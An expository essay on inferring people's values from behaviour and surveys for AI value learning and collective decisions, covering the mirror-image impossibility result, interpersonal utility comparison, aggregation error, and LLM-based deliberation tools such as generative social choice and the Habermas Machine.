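An estimator with enough records of someone's behaviour, such as votes, ratings and survey answers, can often predict what they will do next without resembling them. But an AI that chooses on Bob's behalf also has to know what he wants, and very different wants can produce the same behaviour. To infer his wants from his behaviour, it needs an assumption about how people's values lead to their actions. An estimator that uses self-simulation takes this assumption from its own mind, which works only if the target's mind is similar. There is a proof that observation alone is not enough to learn how values lead to actions.

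### Bob and his mirror image

Early methods of inverse reinforcement learning inferred a reward function, which gives a number for each action in each situation, by assuming that people always choose the best action. Most later methods assume "noisy rationality", in which people choose better actions more often but sometimes slip. But people also make systematic mistakes, and a system that allows only for random slips can take a repeated mistake for a preference.

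In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong examine what an observer can infer about an agent without assuming anything about how rational it is. They describe an agent as a reward function plus a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's biases. Even an observer who knows what the agent would do in every situation cannot work out the reward function, because for any reward function there is some planner that would turn it into the same behaviour.

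One such planner always picks the option with the lowest evaluation. Suppose Bob has a mirror image who uses this planner and has the opposite utilities. Not building the flood barrier still scores zero for the mirror image.

| | Bob | Mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of the barrier in a flood | +60 | −60 |
| Utility of the barrier without a flood | −20 | +20 |
| Option chosen | Highest evaluation | Lowest evaluation |
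| If the credence in a flood is 0.1 | −12, so opposes | +12, so opposes |
| If the credence in a flood is 0.3 | +4, so supports | −4, so supports |

The two vote the same way at every credence, so watching Bob in more situations would not show which of them he is. Asking him would not help either, because the mirror image answers surveys as perversely as he votes. The earlier derivations for surveys excluded the mirror image by assuming that errors in people's reports average zero, a sensible assumption that no survey could establish.

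When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, following Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Two minus signs turn a program for Bob into a program for his mirror image, so neither is meaningfully simpler. Other readings are probably simpler than the truth. Bob might want nothing and act on a fixed set of reflexes, or he might be perfectly rational and value doing exactly what he does in each situation. These readings require little more than a description of his behaviour, while a realistic account also has to describe his biases in detail. In one experiment Mindermann and Armstrong cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, and a realistic account would have to explain why this effect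 seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Mindermann and Armstrong prove that the mirror image is about as simple as the original, provided the programming language can express basic operations such as negation briefly. They conjecture, but do not prove, that a realistic account is more complex than the reflexes, partly because evidence shows that people's judgments about rationality are complicated and inconsistent.

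The ambiguity could lead an AI acting on Bob's behalf to harm him. Suppose that, as far as the AI knows, the barrier could be worth anything from −U to +U to him. If the AI builds it, Bob may lose U. If the AI tosses a coin to decide, its expected loss may be as high as U/2, and no other policy has a better worst case. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a general theorem by Everitt and colleagues that for any policy, there is some reward function under which the loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

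An estimator that only has to forecast the referendum can ignore this, because Bob and his mirror image vote the same way. An estimator meant to serve Bob needs what Mindermann and Armstrong call "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Raileanu and colleagues built such an assumption into their game-playing agents, which modelled the other player as pursuing a goal the way they would themselves. The proof shows that some such assumption is necessary, but not whether it has to involve similarity to the estimator.

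### The empathy module

In everyday life, nobody wonders whether Bob is his own mirror image. In an online post, *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, Armstrong suggests this is because people have an "empathy module" that models other people's motives and rationality, much as simulation theorists suppose. The module is similar from person to person, and it gives similar results when people apply it to themselves. People therefore mostly agree about what someone wants, which makes motives look like facts that any observer could discover.

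Armstrong thinks this module is a product of human evolution and could have been different. One reason is that it fails badly on things that aren't people, as when we attribute motives to the wind or the stock market. With a weaker module, people would make fewer of these mistakes but more mistakes about each other. Armstrong expects that humans and an alien species would misread each other's motives no matter how much information they had.

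Even humans agree only approximately about one another's motives and rationality. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and experiments in which people disagreed about which choices were rational. People in a homogeneous population presumably agree more about one another's motives, so an estimator could rely on their judgments more safely.

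Empathy also helps people to predict each other. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong argues that accurate prediction is a sign of having found the right motives only for those who already have the empathy module. Human goals and the human way of predicting behaviour evolved together, so people can use one process to infer goals and predict behaviour. An AI might find it easier to predict people in some other way. It could predict human behaviour perfectly and still conclude that humans are fully rational, and in Armstrong's view it "would not be wrong".

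A commenter, Veedrac, replied that having several models of something does not make it subjective. The numbers on a temperature scale could rise or fall as things get hotter, and neither version is simpler, yet some things really are hotter than others. Similarly, Veedrac considered it a fact that people prefer a happy life to one of pure agony. Armstrong denied that a generic outside observer would attribute any specific preferences to people, but thought that preferences in a subjective sense were enough to work with. An AI's designers may not have to settle this dispute, because even if Bob's preferences are as real as temperature, the AI cannot tell from his behaviour alone which of two outcomes he prefers.

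### Teaching motives with examples

Human labels could provide that information. A commenter on *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning* argued that people learn what a motive is the same way they learn what a doorknob is, without a special module. They come across some typical examples, notice what these have in common and attach the word to it. Armstrong replied that doorknobs exist in the world, whereas motives are interpretations that people put on agents, and very different interpretations can be equally valid.

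The commenter then described a new factory worker who hears a colleague say that a machine is "flooping". A flooping machine usually makes a certain noise and has a loose belt or a gear out of place. The worker gradually learns what flooping is, although some borderline cases would puzzle even the colleague. In the same way, aliens could learn "wants to take a walk" from labelled examples, then "wants to braid their hair", and eventually the general concept of wanting. They would have to sort the world into categories roughly as humans do, but would not need human motives or biases. The commenter accepted Mindermann and Armstrong's proof, but thought that it applied to fitting a mathematical reward function to people, and that such a function describes people poorly anyway.

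The two positions are closer than they look, because labels are themselves normative assumptions. Anyone who labels Bob as wanting a dry house has already ruled out the mirror image. If the commenter is right, an AI can take the missing assumption from the people it is modelling instead of from itself, but those people must still be similar enough to one another for their labels to agree. The method is also weakest in unusual situations, where labellers disagree or have no opinion, and an AI that searches widely for the best outcome may often encounter them.

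### An AI that decides differently

An AI that assumes other people make decisions the way it does can misjudge their values, even if it handles the mirror image correctly. Suppose Bob can buy a private barrier for his house. It costs 20 and would save him a loss of 320 in a flood, so he should buy it whenever the risk is above 20/320, or 6.25%. But Bob ignores any risk below 15% and buys only above that level. An AI that computes expected utility, and assumes that Bob does too, will conclude that protection in a flood is worth 20/0.15 to him, or about 133. If the risk is 10%, the AI will decline the barrier for him, although buying it would gain him 32 − 20 = 12 on average. Seeing him refuse more barriers at the same price would make the AI more confident in its wrong estimate.

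Varying the barrier's price would help. Bob would also wait for a 15% risk before buying a barrier that costs 10, which implies a value of only 67 for the same protection. He would buy one that costs 80 at any risk above 25%, which implies the correct value of 320. If the AI assumes that the value of protection does not depend on its price, it can infer that Bob ignores small risks and that 320 is correct.

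The AI can make this inference without ignoring small risks itself, but it needs the assumption about prices, because the same purchases would also fit a perfectly rational person who valued protection more when it was expensive. An AI unlike the people it serves can therefore learn their values, but only if its designers or the people themselves supply suitable assumptions. More data will not correct a bad assumption that fits the data as well as a good one does.

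### Estimating values and mistakes together

Even a correct assumption about how an agent decides may not be enough to identify its values. In *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020) showed this with simulated players of the ultimatum game. One player demands part of a sum of 1,000, and the other accepts or rejects the split. After a rejection, neither gets anything. Each simulated player's demand is a weighted average of the demand its values favour, which depends on how it ranks wealth against fairness, and the demand that seems normal to it. The normal demand is halfway between the lowest demand the player has seen rejected and the highest it has seen accepted.

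Suppose a player has seen a demand of 560 accepted and one of 640 rejected, so the midpoint, 600, seems normal. If its values favour 700 and it gives them a weight of one half, it will demand 650. A player whose values favour 800 but have a weight of one quarter will also demand 650. If the next responder rejects this, the midpoint stays at 600 and both players demand 650 again, so the observer still cannot tell them apart. If the responder accepts, the midpoint rises to 645, and the two players demand about 673 and 684.

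The estimator was given this exact decision rule and searched 19,392 combinations of values and weights for those that best fitted the demands. After ten rounds, it often still found more than one best-fitting combination. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues then let it query the player in two ways.

| Evidence | Cases with a single best answer | Average number of extra questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rounds of observation | 57.4% | none |
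| Also asking for further demands and accepting or rejecting them | 86.7% | 8.2 |
| Also asking what the player would demand if an earlier reply had been different | 83.5% | 1.8 |

The questions helped because they put the player in situations it had not yet faced. The simulated players never made random errors, and their values never changed, so real people's values would be harder to infer. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also doubt that people could easily answer the second kind of question, which requires them to remember and reimagine an earlier round.

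An estimator usually has to learn an agent's decision rule as well as its values. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts tried to infer both from the choices of three language models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B). The models played three games with a scripted partner: one about paying into a shared fund, one about paying to prevent a collective loss, and one about drawing on a resource that could run out. A model that pays in little might care little about its partner, or it might fail to think ahead.

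Abels and colleagues represent values by the weights a model gives to its own money, its partner's money, the gap between them and the environment. Five other numbers describe its decision-making:

- how reliably it chooses better actions
- how much it discounts the future
- how often it looks only one round ahead
- how strongly it tends to repeat its last action
- how often it acts at random.

They estimated all of these together, using 500 scenarios per game. They also told the language models what rule the partner followed, so that mistaken beliefs about the partner would not look like values.

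The joint estimates predicted choices in new scenarios better than a version that estimated values but assumed nearly perfect planning. Abels and colleagues had given the models written instructions about what to value, and the joint estimates also predicted better than a version that fixed the values at these instructions and estimated only the decision-making parameters. When estimates from one game were applied to the other games without refitting, they usually predicted the chosen action at least as accurately as assuming that the model pursued its instructions perfectly.

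Because the models were instructed to hold particular values, the estimates can be compared with the intended values, which is rarely possible with people. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.87 to 0.92 across the games, but some estimates varied a great deal from one game to another. When the instructions were to care only about the environment, which should give it a weight of 1, the average estimate was 0.99 in the game about preventing a loss but only 0.42 in the one about a shared resource. The models may have applied the instructions differently in different games, or the method may have failed to separate values from decision-making.

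The estimates also depended on the kind of behaviour observed. Without special instructions, all three models seemed to value their partner's money about as much as their own in standard tests of preferences, but they gave it almost no weight in the games. An estimator that used only the tests would have predicted much more generous behaviour in the games than the models showed.

Abels and colleagues acknowledge that estimating values and decision-making jointly does not guarantee a unique way to separate them. In their method, the number for how reliably a model chooses better actions cannot be negative, which rules out explaining a choice by a systematic preference for worse actions. Their starting assumptions also favour nearly optimal decisions. The results show that such assumptions can be useful even when the estimator, here a set of equations, works nothing like its target.

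### Harsanyi's similarity postulate

Separating Bob's values from his mistakes does not reveal how strong those values are compared with Ann's. If all Bob's utilities were ten times as large, he would evaluate the barrier at −120 instead of −12 and make the same choices, so a forecast of his vote would not change. But the comparisons between Ann and Bob so far, including the spread of 306 and the 35-point error of full projection, assumed a common scale.

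The economist John Harsanyi argued that people can compare utilities because the same psychological laws apply to everyone. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives the formula

Uᵢ(A) = V(A, Rᵢ)

where A is a situation and Rᵢ lists the characteristics that make person *i*'s utilities differ from other people's, such as their genes, education and experience. V is the same for everyone. To estimate Bob's utility for the barrier, Ann would ask what it would be worth to her if she had his resources and characteristics. Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, explains that Harsanyi called the assumption behind this the similarity postulate. It holds that someone who fully imagines being in another person's place will have the same preferences as that person.

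This assumes much less than full projection or the Shared Value Prior, since people's values can differ as much as their characteristics do. It is also harder to test, because if two people seem to get different utility from the same situation, a defender can always say their characteristics differ. Harsanyi admitted that nobody knows the true form of V, and expected significant errors in judging people from very different cultures. He also thought some comparisons might be impossible, such as deciding whether admirers of an obscure kind of abstract art truly enjoy it or are deceiving themselves.

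According to Gandjour, Harsanyi defended the postulate as the simplest and least arbitrary hypothesis. Simplicity did not help with Bob's mirror image, so it seems a weak basis for the scale of his utilities too. The philosopher Mauro Rossi defended the postulate differently in 2011, arguing that people can interpret one another's behaviour only if they believe that others would form the same preferences in the same circumstances. Even if people need this belief, it could be false.

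Evolution might provide better grounds for assuming that human minds are similar. Goldman, the simulation theorist, suggested in 1995 that natural selection has made humans "hyper-similar", which would make simulation reliable for comparing utilities. Schulz (2025), in *Intraspecific economics*, compares this with the argument that human livers all work in much the same way because of common ancestry and natural selection. He objects that cultural learning is crucial to how human minds develop, so minds need not be as alike as livers. He still thinks a theory of how genes, culture and technology evolve together could justify some comparisons. An AI does not share human ancestry, so ancestry gives it no reason to think that its own scale matches a human's.

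### Tradeoff constants

Narens and Skyrms (2018), in *Accommodation dynamics for comparing utilities with others*, do without the similarity postulate. In their example, Adam and Eve have to decide who will wash the dishes, and each has an opinion about how much the other minds. A tradeoff constant expresses this opinion. Adam's constant is the range from Eve's worst outcome to her best, divided by the range from his own worst to his best, with both measured on his scale *u*:

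a = [u(Eve's best) − u(Eve's worst)] / [u(Adam's best) − u(Adam's worst)]

Eve has a constant for the same ratio, based on her own scale. Changing the zero point or unit of either scale does not change the constants.

When Adam and Eve disagree, each moves their constant towards the other's. Narens and Skyrms prove that the constants converge if the new gap is always smaller than the old one and depends continuously on it. A shrinking gap must approach some limit. If that limit were above zero, the same rule would shrink it further, so the limit must be zero.

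Suppose that for both Ann and Bob, the best outcome is the barrier with a flood and the worst is the barrier without one. Ann thinks that Bob's range is 0.6 times hers, and Bob thinks it is 1.4 times hers. After each disagreement, Ann moves her figure one-eighth of the way towards Bob's, and Bob moves his one-quarter of the way towards Ann's. Narens and Skyrms use these rates in an example. The figures become 0.7 and 1.2 after the first disagreement and about 0.76 and 1.08 after the second. Each disagreement reduces the gap between them to five-eighths of its previous size. Ann covers one-third of the initial gap of 0.8, so the figures converge on 0.6 + 0.8/3, or about 0.87.

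Bob's utilities range over 80 points on his scale and Ann's over 110 on hers. If they agree on a constant *c*, each of his points equals 110*c*/80 of hers, so his evaluation of −12 becomes −16.5*c* on her scale.

| Starting constants (Ann, Bob) | Share of the gap closed each time (Ann, Bob) | Agreed constant | Bob's evaluation on Ann's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 1.4 | 1/8, 1/4 | 0.87 | −14.3 |
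| 0.6, 1.4 | 1/4, 1/8 | 1.13 | −18.7 |
| 1.2, 2.0 | 1/8, 1/4 | 1.47 | −24.2 |

Ann evaluates the barrier at +23. Her gain is larger than Bob's loss in the first two cases but smaller in the third, although their credences and their preferences about the barrier do not change. The constant they agree on is therefore a convention. It can be any number between their starting estimates, depending on how far each person moves, and different starting estimates can lead to a different answer. Their agreement is not evidence that they have discovered the truth, though they may come to believe they have.

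Comparing agreements among three people can show that not all of them are objectively correct. Suppose Adam and Eve agree that multiplying Eve's utilities by 2 converts them to Adam's scale, and Adam and a third person, Susanne, agree that multiplying Adam's by 2 converts them to Susanne's. Multiplying Eve's utilities by 4 should then convert them to Susanne's scale. If Eve and Susanne have separately agreed to multiply by 3, at least one of the three agreements must be objectively incorrect. Narens and Skyrms think that experiments could produce such cases, but they report none.

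An AI could learn a couple's convention from how they divide the chores, without resembling either of them. But most of the town's 10,000 residents have never had to settle anything with one another, so they have no convention to learn. Adding residents to an existing scale one at a time, with one new constant for each, would be an easier way to build one than reconciling about 50 million separate pairs.

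The process also favours the person who concedes less. If both people close a fixed share of the gap each time, the agreed constant ends up closer to that person's starting point. Bob could therefore make his losses count for more by starting with a high estimate and conceding slowly. Narens and Skyrms recognise that people may behave strategically, but their proof does not cover cases where this keeps the gap from shrinking.

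## How estimation errors affect decisions made for a group

A council deciding on the flood barrier for the whole town needs more than Bob's evaluation. It might build the barrier if the residents' average evaluation is above zero. That average makes sense only if their utilities share a scale, which behaviour alone cannot establish. If they do share one, the council could still decide well using estimates that are wrong for most individuals, provided that the errors cancel out across the town.

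### Why projection errors do not cancel

Let dₑ and dⱼ be the deviations of the estimator and resident *j* from the town's average evaluation, so that full projection is wrong about resident *j* by dₑ − dⱼ. Across all N residents, the dⱼ terms add up to zero, because they are deviations from the residents' own average. The estimator's deviation is the same every time, so it stays:

(1/N) Σ (dₑ − dⱼ) = dₑ

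If the estimator is a randomly chosen resident, the expected squared error in the average is therefore τ², whether the town has a hundred residents or ten million. Averaging cancels only half of the 2τ² expected for a single target.

If *n* randomly chosen residents each report once, the expected squared error in the average is (τ² + σ²)/n. This assumes that reporting errors are independent and average zero, and that the sample is a small part of the town. The table uses Ann and Bob's town, where τ² is about 306 and σ² is 100.

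| Method | Error for one resident | Error for the town's average |
|---|---|---|
| Projection by a random resident | 612 | 306 |
| Projection by the AI at +45.5 | 1,906 | 1,600 |
| 2 random reports | 509 | 203 |
| 20 random reports | 327 | 20 |

Surveys become more accurate than projection at the same number of reports in both columns, but extra reports help the council much more. The survey error levels off at 306 for a single resident but keeps shrinking towards zero for the average.

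If the council averaged projections from 20 different residents, most of the errors would cancel, but this would amount to surveying those 20 residents. Twenty copies of one AI would all make the same error. Language models that predict each resident separately fall between these cases. Suppose a model's predictions have a mean squared error of 400, of which 100 comes from a bias shared by every prediction and 300 is independent across residents. Over 10,000 residents, the mean squared error of the average is 100 + 300/10,000, or about 100. Reports from four residents would be about as accurate as the 10,000 predictions.

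### Errors that change the choice

When an AI chooses between two projects, only the difference between its two estimation errors affects the choice. Suppose the council can afford either the barrier, which residents evaluate at 5.5 on average, or a relief channel, which they evaluate at 3.5. An AI that overestimates both by 40 points predicts 45.5 and 43.5, and correctly picks the barrier. A second AI is exactly right about the barrier but overestimates the channel by 3 points. It predicts 5.5 and 6.5, and picks the channel, which residents evaluate 2 points lower on average than the barrier.

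The 40-point offset becomes harmful if the council can also choose to do nothing, because doing nothing scores zero by definition and the offset doesn't change that score. The AI would then build a barrier that residents evaluated at −30.

Someone who projects their own evaluations onto a group may well make errors of similar size and direction on similar options. If evaluations of the two projects have the same spread and a correlation of *r*, the expected squared error in the difference between the averages is 2τ²(1 − r). In the town, that is 612 if the evaluations are unrelated and 61 if *r* is 0.9. A resident who likes every kind of flood defence more than the neighbours do can therefore still rank the options much as they would. At *r* = 0.9, a survey needs five people instead of two, each rating both projects, to be more accurate than a random resident's projection.

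If every option's estimated average is within *e* of its true average, the option with the highest estimate is at most 2*e* worse than the best option. The worst case occurs when the estimator overrates its choice by *e* and underrates the best option by *e*.

### The people most affected

An estimate can be close to the average evaluation and still miss what matters most about a decision. Suppose 9,500 residents evaluate the barrier at +8, while 500 residents of a street that would receive the diverted water evaluate it at −42. The average is 5.5. An estimator from the majority that predicts +8 for everyone is exactly right about 95% of the town and only 2.5 points too high about the average, but it is 50 points too high about everyone on that street.

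If the council goes by the average, it would build the barrier with or without this error. But with the error, it would not know to compensate the 500 residents or redesign the barrier to protect them. A small random survey might not reveal the problem either, since a sample of 20 has a 36% chance of including nobody from the street. Asking a few people who live there would reveal it at once, if someone thought to ask.

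### Probably approximately aligned policies

In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) derive how much an AI planner would need to know to make a long series of decisions for a society. They call a policy *aligned* if it always takes the actions that maximise expected social welfare, with later welfare discounted. They call a policy *probably approximately aligned* if, from any given starting point, it comes within a tolerance ε of the best possible welfare with probability at least 1 − δ.

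Their planner uses a world model to estimate how likely each action is to lead to each future state of society. For each candidate action, it samples *K* possible next states from the model and asks *n* randomly chosen assessors how much they would value each one. It combines their answers into a score, repeats this for the actions that could follow, and takes the action with the highest estimated total.

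Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that such a policy exists, for any ε above zero and any δ from 0 up to but not including 1, if the world model satisfies

D(p, p̂) < ε²(1 − γ)⁶ / (8ΔU²)

for every state and action. Here p is the true probability distribution over next states and p̂ is the model's. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they move apart. ΔU is the range of possible utilities, and γ is the discount factor, the weight on each period's welfare relative to the period before.

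This condition is very strict. Suppose the planner may fall short by a tenth of the possible range of total welfare, and an event's true probability is 50%. With γ = 0.5, so that the future quickly stops mattering, the model's estimate has to be within about 0.6 percentage points of the truth. With γ = 0.9, it has to be within 0.025 percentage points.

The required number of assessors looks more encouraging at first. If welfare is the average utility, it is enough to ask

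n = N / (1 + N/2K)

people out of a society of N. This never exceeds 2K, however large the society. But K is itself large. With a perfect world model, two possible actions, γ = 0.5, the same tolerance and 95% confidence, their formulas give a K of about 2.5 million. The planner would have to consult about 9,980 of the town's 10,000 residents, or up to five million people in a large country. These numbers are sufficient for the guarantee but may not be necessary, because the proof allows for the worst case at every step.

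The proof also assumes that people's preferences never change, that assessors can take in the whole state of society, and that they report their utilities accurately. An AI that predicted the assessors' answers instead of asking them would add further error. If its predictions of average utility are off by as much as *b*, the total loss can reach 2b/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.5, an error of 5% of the utility range could use up the whole tolerance. Adding more simulated assessors would not help if they all shared the same error.

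The guarantee does not cover a society that judges each outcome by how its worst-off member fares. Only one person may be in that position, and a random sample of *n* people from a population of N misses that person with probability 1 − n/N. With 20 assessors in the town, that probability is 99.8%.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer think it unlikely that such a policy could be the main way to make social decisions. They suggest using the same estimates to filter the actions of another AI. The filter permits only actions that, with high probability, leave society able to reach a minimum level of future welfare. A less accurate world model requires a wider safety margin, so the filter blocks more actions, and if the model is inaccurate enough, it blocks all of them. This seems a better use of poor estimates, because the AI does less when less is known, but inaction can also do harm, such as when a river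 is about to flood.

### Generative social choice

A council may also want a summary of what residents think before deciding. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), who introduced generative social choice, use a language model to produce a short slate of statements that represents a population proportionally. For a slate of five, the model writes a statement meant to get the highest possible ratings from a fifth of the people. They assign that statement to the fifth predicted to like it best, set those people aside, and repeat the process with everyone left.

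If the model writes the best possible statements and predicts ratings perfectly, the slate satisfies "balanced justified representation". This means that no group of at least a fifth of the people would all give some other statement a certain rating or better while all rating their assigned statement below that level. The 500 residents on the affected street would be too small a group for this guarantee to cover with five statements, and would need a slate of 20.

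To test the predictions, Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents for their views on abortion and had each rate five statements from 0 to 6. GPT-4o then predicted each rating from the person's written answers and their other four ratings. Its predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two actual ratings differed, it ordered them correctly 86.7% of the time, and it rarely made a mistake when they differed by more than one point. Accuracy was still 83.3% when both ratings were of the same statement, so the predictions did not depend only on which statements were popular.

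A new sample of 100 people then rated the finished slate. The researchers used these ratings to match 20 people to each statement, so the results don't depend on predicting any of these people's ratings correctly. Of the 100, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". This is a good result for the slate but weaker evidence for the method, because a slate that GPT-4o wrote in one step from everyone's answers satisfied 78.

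In the sequel, Boehmer and colleagues bound the loss that prediction errors can cause. If every predicted utility is within β of the truth, and the generated statements fall short of the requested utility by at most δ, a group large enough to deserve a statement can lose at most 2β + δ. As with the 2*e* above, β is doubled because the model may underrate the statement a group would have liked and overrate the one it gets. They also prove that no method using equally inaccurate predictions can guarantee a smaller maximum loss. If the model finds statements with only 80% of the best achievable support, a group must be 1.25 times as large for the guarantee to cover it.

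The 0.93 from the abortion survey cannot be used as β, because it is an average and β is a maximum. On a scale from 0 to 6, an error of 3 points about a few people is enough to make the guarantee empty. Typical results are better than the worst case. In 100 simulated populations, the more thorough version of the method had no violations with perfect information. With mild errors of every kind, it had at least one violation in 45 populations, but people's average utility fell only from 4.49 to 4.26. With errors twice as large, every population had a violation.

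Boehmer and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on 51 people who had voted on proposals for the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. For 84% of them, GPT-4o gave higher average scores to five comments they had voted for than to five they had voted against, which is an easier task than predicting a single vote. A different GPT-4o prompt, rather than people, rated the slates from this second system, so a bias common to both prompts could have made the slates look better than they were. The two prompts' results for individual users correlated at only 0.13, which Boehmer and colleagues take as a sign of independence. It may also mean that neither prompt measures the strength of people's preferences well.

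### The Habermas Machine

Other systems look for one statement that a whole group can accept. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained a reward model to predict, from a person's written opinion, how far that person would agree with a proposed statement. A language model wrote 16 candidate statements for each small group, and the system chose the one with the best predicted agreement. People preferred the chosen statements to those from a similar system without the predictions. When the researchers secretly left out someone's opinion, that person was more likely to dissent, so the statements did depend on whose opinions were included.

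The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind presented in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), built on this design. Its reward model predicts how each member would rank the candidate statements, and the system uses those rankings to hold a simulated election. The members then rank several of the resulting statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner, and the system uses the criticisms to revise the winning statement.

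Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants with brief training and a financial incentive, not professionals. The 56% figure depends on the quality of the writing as well as the predictions, so it does not measure how accurately the reward model predicts any one person.

The criticisms seem to have protected minorities. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 0.36. Members could not have made this correction if the machine had only predicted their reactions.

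Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, trained language models to write criticisms in place of particular people. They judged these stand-ins by whether the group ended up with a statement as good as the one it would reach with the people's own criticisms. By this standard, a stand-in can be wrong about anything that doesn't affect how good the statement is.

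A mistake about one person often makes no difference to the group's decision, but similar mistakes about everyone add up. When trained models wrote criticisms in place of people, the group's predicted approval of the final statement fell little or not at all. When small untrained models did so, another model's ratings of the statement were 13% lower than with real criticisms if one person was replaced, and 30% lower if everyone was.

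However, judging a stand-in by outcomes can miss serious errors. Jarrett and colleagues noticed that the mediator tends to disregard criticisms unlike the others. A stand-in could therefore badly misrepresent the one person with an unusual objection and still pass the test, because the mediator might have ignored the real objection too.

### Prediction and consent

The main defence of these systems is that prediction lets more people influence more decisions. In *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) note that democracies already rely on intermediaries because citizens cannot take part in everything. They explore giving each voter a "digital twin" so that the voter can take part in more. The Habermas Machine writes a statement in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes, and Tessler and colleagues think newer models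 could handle hundreds of participants at once. A resident who would never have attended a meeting about the barrier may be better off with an imperfect prediction than with no influence.

The objection is that correctly predicting what people would say is not the same as getting their consent. *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation* (2026), which applies the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's ideas to AI in medicine, argues that the people affected by a decision are the ones entitled to present their own interests. If the council only predicts a resident's views, the resident has no chance to argue, bargain or refuse.

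People also change their minds when they take part. In the Habermas Machine experiments, participants said their view had moved closer to the group's in about 30% of rounds. Even a perfect prediction of the view someone held beforehand could therefore differ from what they would have agreed to afterwards.

In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) question the ambition to scale participation. They reviewed a 2023 OpenAI programme that paid ten teams to design ways for the public to influence AI and also helped fund the work on generative social choice. In their view, the projects shared several mostly unspoken assumptions. They encourage other forms of participation, which might come from outside the technology industry.

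Developers of these systems accept part of the objection. Jarrett and colleagues intend their stand-ins for simulations, not as substitutes for human accountability, and Boehmer and colleagues say their method should at most inform political decisions. Fish and colleagues propose a "trust, but verify" approach in which participants would vote on the finished slate alongside statements that other participants had written, and would adopt the slate only if the votes revealed no neglected group. This would catch many prediction errors, but participants cannot vote for an option that the predictions removed before anyone saw it, so whoever controls the predictions still controls which options reach the vote.

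The argument from scale is strongest when there are thousands of options and each matters a little to everyone. It is much weaker for the 500 residents on the affected street. At about 8 pence per judgment, the rate in the PRISM-X study, asking all of them about the barrier would cost around £40. They are also the people whose evaluations an estimator from the majority is most likely to get wrong, and whose consent matters most.
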